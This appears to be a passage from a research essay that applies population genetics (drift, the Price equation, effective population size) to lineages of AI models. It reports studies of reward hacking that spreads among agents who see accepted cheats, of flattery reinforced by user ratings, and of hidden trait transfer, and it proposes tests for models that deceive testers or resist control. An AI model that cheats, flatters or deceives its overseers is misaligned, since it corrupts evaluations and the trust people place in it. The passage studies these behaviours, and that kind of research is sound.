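Copying between lineages makes them less independent. Suppose one of ten lineages is the leader, and each of the other nine takes a given trait from the leader with probability m and from its own predecessor otherwise. Without copying, every lineage has one successor and N_e is infinite, as in the earlier case of companies that only replace their own models. With m = 10%, N_e for the trait is 36, and with m = 50% it is 3.3. Heavy copying therefore brings back drift, because the other lineages inherit whatever untested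 quirks the leader has.

Copying also spreads a successful trait without any lineage dying. If a trait starts in one of ten lineages, and each lineage without it has a 20% chance of adopting it per generation, an average of 9.4 lineages will have it after 12 generations. To reach nine lineages in the same time by displacing rivals, the trait would need an advantage of about 44% per generation. The small number of company failures since 2023 is therefore weak evidence that traits are not spreading.

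*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how reward hacking spreads among AI agents that can see one another's work. Its 17 experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 34% after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. On a new problem, agents cheated 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if they had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

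No agent had to outcompete another for the behaviour to spread, and rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. The agents copied what they read, but their weights did not change, so a later model would inherit the behaviour only if a developer trained it on records of such work or placed it in a similar group.

Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when innovations pass freely between lineages, because the lines of descent become tangled. This is a good objection to predictions about which lineage will win, but a weaker one to predictions about which traits will spread. Bacteria exchange genes for antibiotic resistance, and selection still favours those genes strongly wherever doctors use antibiotics. In AI, a trait that makes models more attractive to copy could spread through every lineage in the same way.

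### Retraining as drift

Gilestro's September 2026 paper gives the most detailed account of inheritance through model outputs. Its "population" is the set of examples that one model trains on, not a set of companies, so the size of that population gives no information about N_e among frontier developers.

Gilestro models a new generation by drawing n examples from the parent's outputs and optionally adding m verified real examples. Each item of knowledge, such as a fact or a skill, then has the same frequency in the new generation as in the combined sample. Without real examples, this is exactly the Wright–Fisher model.

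Gilestro's image generator lost variety faster than this model predicts. Two networks that generated sequences lost it more slowly than predicted, because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. Adding one adjustable bias to the model's copying step reproduced either pattern.

Real examples play the part of immigrants, which bring lost variants back into a small population. If H* is the diversity of the real data, measured as the chance that two random items differ, the model's diversity settles at

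H = H*·m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²).

When n is much larger than m, this is close to H*·2m/(2m + 1). One real example per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, whether the model trains on hundreds of outputs or on millions. Conservation biologists have a similar rule that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from losing most of its diversity.

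The number of real examples matters more than their share of the total because two effects cancel. A larger sample of the parent's outputs dilutes the real examples, but it also slows the drift they have to offset. Gilestro's simulations matched the formula to within 0.5%. In trained networks, real data reduced the loss in every case, but the benefit came more gradually than in the simulations. The image generator needed about 10% real data, while the simulation needed 5%.

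Rare items can disappear without much change in overall diversity. An item with frequency p appears at least once among m real examples with probability 1 − e^(−mp). A skill that occurs once in 10,000 real examples therefore has about a 63% chance of appearing in a generation that includes 10,000 of them. Choosing the real examples deliberately helps preserve rare items. When Gilestro devoted a fixed amount of real data to one of ten topics, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when he spread the same amount evenly across all ten.

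Frontier developers use far more than ten real examples, so this kind of drift should hardly affect their models' common behaviours. It could still remove rare behaviours, including a rarely needed safeguard, if developers neither test for them nor collect data about them.

### Averaging and merging

Developers can also combine several parent models, which might mix traits in the way that made breeding so effective. Gilestro compares training on the pooled outputs of several models to blending inheritance, the old idea that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that blending would halve a rare favourable trait at every cross, so selection could never establish it. Mendel's discovery that genes are passed on whole solved this problem for organisms, but it returns for models when their parents' traits are averaged.

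Suppose a fraction q of the parents each have a rare item at frequency p. The child's expected frequency is q·p, however many parents contribute. Pooling ten parents instead of choosing one at random makes the item up to ten times as likely to be present, but also up to ten times as rare when it is. For a very rare item these effects cancel, so its chance of survival stays the same. More common items survive better under pooling because the result depends less on which parents are chosen.

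Gilestro tested a related operation, averaging the weights of language models that had each specialised in one kind of task. On hard tasks, merging three specialists this way scored 0.41, no better than the best of them, while sending each question to the right specialist scored 0.50. On easier tasks, where merging dilutes less of what is valuable, merged models of the same size scored 0.87 against 0.81 for the best parent, so merging can produce a model better than any of its parents, as recombination did in the long-legged mice.

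Repeated merging was riskier. In Gilestro's six-generation test with three lineages of language models, accuracy fell to 0.27 when lineages always merged with a contemporary, compared with 0.80 when they never merged. Keeping a merged model only when it beat its unmerged parent gave 0.79, and merging with an ancestor from three generations earlier gave 0.66.

Differences in training did not by themselves make models incompatible. Gilestro trained pairs of image classifiers apart for up to 6.4 times as long as their original training, and they still merged well. Merging failed when the parents had learned contradictory labels for the same inputs, and the merged classifier's accuracy fell from 97% to 3% as the share of these labels rose. In the language-model lineages, however, the timing of collapse depended on how many generations had passed and was not explained by such conflicts. The experiments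 did not establish why the number of generations mattered.

Rivals that keep their weights secret cannot merge their models this way, although anyone can merge compatible open-weight models. For closed lineages, the nearest equivalent is to train on several rivals' outputs at once, which dilutes any disposition that only one of them has. If a student trained equally on the outputs of ten teachers and only one had a certain disposition, that disposition would be a tenth as common in the student's training data as in that teacher's outputs.

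## Whether to count companies, models or running copies

Ten developers that each run a million copies of one model could count as a population of ten, with a drift threshold of 10%, or as a population of ten million, with a threshold of 0.00001%. The right count depends on the trait. An individual adds to the population for a trait only if it can carry its own version of that trait and pass it on. A tendency stored in a model's weights differs only between different sets of weights, so running more copies doesn't increase the population. An instruction in a prompt can differ between two copies of the same model, so for that trait the population consists of prompts.

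The table gives rough figures for five possible levels.

| Level | Number | Time per generation | What varies | What successors inherit | What decides survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3–12 | years | goals, methods, staff | know-how, through people who leave to found companies | revenue and funding |
| Frontier models | about 10 at a time | 4–21 months | weights, data, training | data and methods, sometimes weights | developers' tests, then users |
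| Derivative models | about 650,000 with a recorded parent | weeks to months | weights adjusted for a task | most of what the parent learned | whether other people build on them |
| Running copies | 10,000 in one project, total unknown | minutes to days | conversation, random choices | identical weights, but no experience unless someone saves it | the end of the task, or an update |
| Prompts and agent configurations | about 40 in one search, total unknown | hours | instructions, tools, code | the whole text, with edits | test scores or users' choices |

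### Whole models or checkpoints

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) counts whole trained models and their lineages. A model becomes an individual once its developer freezes its weights and puts it to use. People then copy it, fine-tune it, distil it into a successor or abandon it, and selection consists of differences in how often they do each of these. A single training run is development, like the growth of an embryo, because it changes one individual without replacing it.

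A population of models is Darwinian if it essentially meets Lewontin's three conditions. Models can inherit through a dataset or a training recipe as well as through weights. To apply the Wright–Fisher model, Dalla Riva also assumes that a model's fitness doesn't depend on which rivals exist and that the tasks stay much the same.

Dalla Riva ran such a process on a population of tiny language models. Selection lowered their average error weakly but persistently. The random part of the change matched the Wright–Fisher model, with 96% of the changes inside the range that should contain 95%. Dalla Riva considers the assumptions more plausible in experiments like this than in the commercial market.

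There is also a case for counting checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training. In population-based training, a method that Lo and Zhao cite, developers train several models in parallel and replace the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. This process involves inheritance, variation and unequal reproduction before any model reaches a user. A developer that trains 20 candidates and releases the best one runs a single round of the same process.

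The boundary between a checkpoint and a finished model can also be unclear. In September 2026, OpenAI used an internal model on mathematical problems while still training it, and switched to a further-trained version partway through. Both versions did real work, so both arguably count as individuals, although they came from the same training run.

A thousand successive checkpoints from one run are one lineage, because each replaces the last without competing against it. Only parallel branches compete, and if the developer keeps just one of them, N_e is 1 for that step. The number of candidates therefore indicates how strongly a developer selects, but a larger number doesn't lower the drift threshold.

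### Derivative models

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, passed three million models by 2026, according to Gilestro. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) searched the records of about 2.6 million of these models for parent models. They found 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantised models (compressed to run on cheaper hardware) and 14,455 merged models.

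Fine-tuned models inherit much from their ancestors, and their generations can be short. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports that large models usually keep most of their original representations after fine-tuning. In smaller image models, resemblance to the ancestor fell with each further round of fine-tuning but stayed above that of unrelated models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes a family of 147 models descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, which was released in December 2024. In data from mid-2025, the family already spanned five generations.

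Most models in this population leave no descendants, which limits selection despite the large numbers, faithful inheritance and short generations. Wei and colleagues found only 29,286 models with both a recorded parent and recorded descendants, under 5% of the derivatives. Even these rarely replaced their parents as the starting point for later models. Wei and colleagues counted the models built in the 90 days after each one appeared, and compared the number built on it alone with the number built on its parent alone. Their index runs from −1, when everyone keeps using the parent, to +1, when everyone switches to the new model, and it averaged −0.53. People usually go back to the parent, which discards whatever the derivative had gained, so selection has little chance to accumulate improvements.

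Models also differ greatly in how many descendants they have. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) used a catalogue of 1.86 million models of all kinds to study those that handle both images and text. Three parents accounted for 48.9% of the fine-tuned descendants in his ranking. The shares he lists for the top 15 parents give an N_e of about 8, no larger than the estimates for frontier lineages. Some of those parents may have been popular because they were better, in which case selection explains part of the inequality.

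Many changes among derivatives are also deliberate. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. If the changes were random, the siblings would resemble each other less, because two rounds of fine-tuning separate them and only one separates each from the parent. Fine-tuned models tend to depart from their parents in the same direction, for example by listing support for English alone. The comparison covers the models' published descriptions, not their behaviour, but it suggests that much of the change belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation.

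### Ten thousand copies of one model

The case for counting running copies looks strongest when thousands of them work together. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents settled the problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Quanta Magazine calls the agents autonomous but says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

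At any stage, all the agents ran on the same internal model. Because their weights were identical, no trait stored in the weights could covary with success, so the selection term of the Price equation was zero for every such trait. When a further-trained version became available, OpenAI moved the agents to it, so the weights changed without any agent outcompeting another.

OpenAI varied the agents' prompts, asking some groups to prove that the equations never break down and others to disprove it, and encouraging them to try different approaches. It then used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and wrote new prompts from them. Lo and Zhao write that the search resembles evolution, since it generated variants, kept the promising ones and passed information on to later attempts. That describes the ideas well, but not the model. The relevant population was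 the set of distinct approaches, and OpenAI did not publish how many there were.

Copies also share much of their luck. If the outcomes of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then n copies average out chance only as well as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 1%, 10,000 copies are worth about 99 independent ones, and a million copies are worth about 100. A flaw in the weights or a decision to retire the model affects every copy, which pushes the correlation towards 1 and the effective number towards one. Copies could become separate individuals if they acquired lasting differences and passed them on, as forecasts of autonomous replication assume.

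### A search in which agents do vary

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, is a much better example of an evolving population. The language model behind the agents stays fixed while the code around it varies. Each new agent inherits its parent's tools and working methods, with one proposed improvement based on the parent's failures.

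The search ran for 80 iterations and produced one new agent in each. Many of these agents were siblings or cousins, so the run spanned fewer than 80 generations. The search discarded agents that could no longer edit code, which left about 41 of the 80, plus the original, in an archive of possible parents. The best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. That run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

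Selection was strong by design. An agent with a score of α and n working children had a chance of becoming a parent proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent scoring 50% was therefore about 10.5 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 20% with the same number of children, a selection coefficient of 9.5. For an archive of 42 agents, the drift threshold would be about 2.4%. The second factor halves an agent's chance once it has one working child, which stops a single successful line from taking over. The archive also keeps every working agent, so a useful variant can't disappear by chance.

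These rules seem to have mattered a lot. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working agent, the SWE-bench score reached just 23%. Always choosing the best agent as the parent gave 39.7%, and having the original agent write all the changes gave 39.0%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a search that always followed the current leader would probably have abandoned that line. Some of the difference between single runs could be due to chance, although three repeats of the full method on Polyglot gave similar scores.

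Designers can change the level at which selection acts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of clades to guide its search. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, so an agent with a mediocre score can still be worth keeping if its descendants do well.

Testing more variants per generation brings diminishing returns. In the most favourable case in Lo and Zhao's model, the gain in long-run speed from testing n variants grows roughly as 2·log n, so going from 10 variants to 10,000 would only quadruple the gain. On harder problems, the gain approaches a ceiling.

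### How winners could reach the next frontier model

Selection among prompts or derivatives changes frontier models only if something from those selected enters a later frontier model. Any such change appears in the transmission term of the Price equation for frontier models, so it can occur even when N_e among frontier lineages is small.

There is little evidence that this happens through weights. Cebrian found that only 50 of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text models, or 0.2%, produced a model that handles images and text. About 60% of the models with that ability had no recorded parent. This suggests that the ability came from new founders rather than long chains of derivatives. However, the records can omit even the link between successive major versions such as Qwen2 and Qwen3, as Wei and colleagues point out.

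Training data is a more plausible route, because the outputs of running copies and derivatives can end up in the data for later models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes three lineages in which each model learned from number sequences that its predecessor generated. A preference for owls passed down these lineages for ten generations, even though the researchers filtered out everything except numbers. But every generation started from a fresh copy of the same base model. A new frontier model usually starts from different weights, which makes this kind of hidden transfer much weaker.

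User feedback reaches developers more directly. Thumbs-up ratings from conversations with running copies helped make GPT-4o more flattering, and GPT-4o's supporters later influenced the personality of GPT-5.1. Ordinary use can also supply data. OpenAI considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from two mathematicians working on a related problem helped improve its models.

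Methods can spread between models without any weights or training data. Zhang and colleagues took agent code that had evolved around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. A developer could therefore use the evolved code immediately with its next model, but the improvement would remain in that code unless the developer also trained the model on the agent's work.

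Agents can also influence the next model by helping to build it. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. The agents contribute code and run experiments, while people set priorities and judge the results. A configuration that makes agents more useful to researchers could spread quickly inside OpenAI and affect how it trains the next model.

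Each of these routes exists, but no published study seems to have followed a trait from its spread among derivatives or prompts into a later frontier model, so the size of the effect is unknown. Suppose selection raises the share of derivatives with a tendency from 10% to 60%, and their outputs make up 2% of the data that shapes this tendency in the next frontier model. If the model reflects the average of its data, the tendency rises by one percentage point. If the developer rewards the model directly for whatever users liked in the derivatives, most of the change could carry over in a single generation.

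## How selection could be told from chance in so short a record

A dozen generations are enough to show that frontier models cheat less, or flatter more, than they used to, but finding the cause is harder. Lineages that already behaved this way may have grown faster, or developers may have changed the behavior within each lineage. If some lineages did grow faster, the reason may have been the behavior, another advantage or luck.

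### A worked example of the Price equation

The Price equation separates the growth of lineages from changes within them. Suppose we test three lineages for the percentage of tasks on which their models cheat. The figures are hypothetical, and a lineage's share means its share of influence on the field.

| Lineage | Share before | Share after | Score before | Successor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
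| A | 50% | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 20 | 10 |
| C | 20% | 30% | 40 | 30 |

The average, weighted by share, falls from 19 to 13.6. If the shares had changed but every successor had kept its predecessor's score, the average would have risen to 22, so the changed shares add 3.0. The successors scored 6, 10 and 10 points lower than their predecessors, so redesign subtracts 8.4 when weighted by the new shares. Selection appears to have raised the rate of cheating while developers lowered it more. Cheating might therefore rise again if developers stopped working on it, which the two averages alone would not show.

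However, the 3.0-point change includes luck as well as selection. Suppose the next generation consists of ten models, each descended from a lineage drawn at random in proportion to the old shares. The average would then typically change by 3.6 points through luck alone, so a change of 3.0 is unremarkable. It would happen if just one of the ten models descended from C instead of A. With a million independent draws, the typical random change would be 0.01 points, and luck of this kind could not explain a change of 3.0.

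A single step cannot show which of these cases applies. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, point out that two measurements of a variant's frequency can be used to estimate its advantage only if one ignores drift. Strong selection in a large population and strong drift in a small one fit the two points equally well. Estimating both the advantage and N_e takes at least three points.

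The redesign term is ambiguous too, because training can change traits that developers did not intend to change. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation for the responses of a single model during reinforcement learning. The population consists of prompt-response pairs, and a pair's reproductive success is the factor by which a training step multiplies its probability. A flattering response stays flattering whichever version of the model produces it, so the transmission term is zero and all of the change comes from selection among responses.

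Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. They rewarded only correct answers and measured how much wrong hints shifted the model towards the suggested option. Over 100 training steps, the selection term closely tracked changes in this tendency, even though the reward did not depend on the tendency. Some of the redesign between one model and the next may therefore come from unintended selection during training.

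They could calculate this selection term because they had both versions of the model and could compare the probabilities each gave to the same responses. Nobody has equivalent data on how much each company influences its rivals. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) cautions that the equation is not always easy to apply outside evolutionary biology. One difficulty for AI is assigning parentage. If C's successor trained partly on A's outputs, some of the successor's influence belongs to A, and changing how that influence is divided changes both terms of the equation.

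### A precedent from English grammar

Linguists faced the same problem with much longer records. Speakers copy the forms they happen to hear, so one form can replace another by chance. *Evolutionary forces in language change* (Ahern, Newberry and colleagues, 2016) noted that the field had largely assumed instead that any substantial change in how often people use competing forms must be caused by selection.

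Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, tested this explanation on 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck". They drew about 704,000 examples from American texts dated 1810 to 2009 and grouped the years into periods. They mainly used the frequency increment test, which Feder and colleagues had developed for genes. It divides each change in a form's share by a quantity proportional to the change drift would typically produce from that starting share over that interval. Under drift, the scaled changes should average about zero, and a t-test checks whether their average differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

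Six of the 36 verbs showed evidence of selection, four of them towards the irregular form. The estimated false-discovery rate was 30%, so about two of the six were probably false positives. Drift could explain the changes in most of the others. The estimated product of N_e and s was 30.5 for the shift from "lighted" to "lit" but 1.7 for "knitted" to "knit", where Newberry and colleagues suspected selection too weak to detect. They also showed that grouping a randomly drifting series into a few periods can produce a smooth S-shaped curve, which linguists often take as evidence of selection.

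The grouping also caused problems for their own test. In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) repeated the analysis with 13 ways of grouping the years. With most groupings, they again found between three and seven verbs under selection, but not always the same ones. No verb gave an unambiguous signal of selection.

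The original series had only 6 to 13 points each, and Karjus and colleagues found that selection of any strength can go undetected in very short series. In their simulations of 200 generations, grouping the data into ten periods made the test miss a 10% advantage more than 90% of the time, because the favoured form took over within a few periods. The test can also misclassify selection as drift if selection favours first one form and then the other.

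Even with a better statistical method, drift was hard to rule out for most of these verbs. Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, found that 27.8% of the older test's results on the verbs were unreliable because the data did not meet its assumptions. Their replacement avoids those assumptions, but its results still varied with the grouping. It worked better on Spanish spelling reforms of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, recovering their dates with good accuracy from word frequencies alone. This suggests that a short record is more useful for detecting a sudden, imposed change than a weak, steady preference.

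The AI record is about as short as the verb records. Grouping GPT's 59 named models into four major versions leaves only three changes to test. Even with twelve generations, a test can detect only a narrow range of advantages. Feder and colleagues estimate that selection is easiest to detect when the advantage is just large enough to bring a variant close to fixation by the end of the record. For a variant that starts at 50% and reaches 95% in twelve generations, their formula gives an advantage of about 25% per generation. A much smaller advantage would change the variant's frequency too little in that time, and a much larger one would bring it close to fixation early, leaving little change to measure in later generations.

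Population size adds a stricter limit. When Feder and colleagues checked their test for false alarms, they kept the number of generations to at most a tenth of the population size, so that drift would rarely fix or eliminate a variant during the record. With ten lineages, the same ratio would allow a record of one generation.

### Parallel change across lineages

Several lineages together can provide evidence of selection that a single short series cannot. If only chance moves a trait, it is equally likely to rise or fall in each lineage. With eight independent lineages, the probability that it moves in a direction named in advance in all of them is (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256. If either shared direction counts, the probability is 1 in 128. Someone who checks ten unrelated traits then has about a 7.5% chance of finding at least one that moved the same way in all eight lineages by chance.

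Biologists use similar reasoning. Feder and colleagues tested the spread of three mutations in laboratory yeast and detected selection for two of them. They concluded that the third was probably beneficial too, because mutations in the same gene had spread in several parallel populations. In linguistics, researchers comparing languages found a recurring cycle in how people express negation. About a century later, Newberry and colleagues found statistical evidence of it within English.

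AI lineages are much less independent than separate yeast populations. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, cites a companion study in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77, possibly because the models learned from much of the same data. If changes in a trait were normally distributed and had this correlation between every pair of lineages, all eight lineages would move in the named direction by chance about 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% if they were independent. Trait changes could be less correlated than forecasting errors, but even with a correlation of 0.5 the probability would be about 11%.

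Copying methods has a similar effect. If six of the eight developers took a trait from the other two, there are at most two independent changes, and the probability of agreement rises to 1 in 4. Spiro lists 14 features of AI architectures that different groups invented independently three to five times. When a stricter rule required separate applications and no shared authors, the counts for attention, normalisation and gating fell from five to four. The list contains only features invented at least three times, so it cannot show how often parallel invention happens. It does suggest that engineers with similar problems find similar solutions, which is a reason to expect parallel change even without competition between lineages.

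Regulation can also make many lineages change at once. If a law requires every developer to reduce flattery and it falls in all eight lineages, those declines share one cause and don't count as eight independent results. A law that applies to only some developers would be more informative, because the others could serve as a comparison group.

Parallel change can therefore be evidence against chance without showing that selection was responsible. Parallel change is better evidence for selection if no developer trained for the trait, few developers copied it, and the lineages with more of the trait gained influence.

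### Predictions that would separate the three positions

Supporters of all three positions can explain almost any single change after the fact. The table lists two predictions for each position that could more easily be proved wrong.

| Position | Prediction | Data needed | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection will shape AI | A trait that helps models spread keeps gaining through changed shares, even while developers reduce it | The same test for predecessors and successors in every lineage, with each lineage's influence | Changed shares add nothing on average, or their effect keeps reversing |
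| Selection will shape AI | Breeding for capability makes models harder to control | Tests of oversight and shutdown on successive models | Control stays level or improves as capability rises |
| Too few lineages | Traits with an advantage of a few per cent do not reliably spread | Experiments that measure the advantage, then records of the trait in independent lineages | Such a trait spreads in most lineages without copying or deliberate training |
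| Too few lineages | Repeated experiments with ten models diverge, while those with thousands change alike | Many populations of small models with the same starting point and rules | Populations of ten change as consistently as large ones |
| Developers' choices matter more | A trait changes soon after developers start to test or train for it, whichever lineages grow | Dates of new tests and training methods, with scores before and after | The trait keeps moving the wrong way for several generations in most lineages |
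| Developers' choices matter more | Traits that nobody trains for show no common trend towards self-preservation | Outside tests that developers have not seen, run on old and new models | Self-preserving behaviour rises steadily in most independent lineages |

A dozen generations could be enough to show whether cheating falls after developers begin to test for it, or to reveal a trait that repeatedly doubles a lineage's influence. They would not be enough to show whether a 1% advantage matters among ten lineages, because the trait would usually fail to spread whether selection was weak or absent. Dalla Riva's assumption that the tasks stay much the same may also not hold over a dozen generations of frontier models.

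Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about whether selecting for cognitive ability erodes control, and this disagreement is easier to test. If models became harder to control even though developers consistently selected for docility, that would be evidence against Boudry's view. But this evidence would not show that competition between lineages was the cause, since training alone could have the same effect.

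A single-generation experiment could test Boudry's claim that a model's propagation does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. A developer could train pairs of candidates that differ mainly in whether they deceive testers, hide which is which, and record which ones its normal release process chooses. If the process favoured the deceptive candidates, their propagation would depend on deception when developers decide which models to keep. Testing many pairs would provide the sample size that the historical record lacks.

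Repeated experiments could also test the small-numbers argument directly. Feder and colleagues analysed 768 yeast populations that had evolved for 500 generations at different sizes. They found clear evidence of adaptation in every population that never fell below about 10,000 cells, but in only about a third of those that repeatedly fell to about 1,000. Researchers could run an AI version by starting many populations from the same small models, keeping ten models per generation in some and a thousand in others, and rewarding the same slight advantage in all. This would show how much population size matters under known conditions, but it would not measure N_e among real developers.

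Historical tests depend on records that developers mostly do not publish. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. Such records would identify each agent's parents and what it inherited from them. To measure selection, developers would also need to keep test results for the candidates they rejected.
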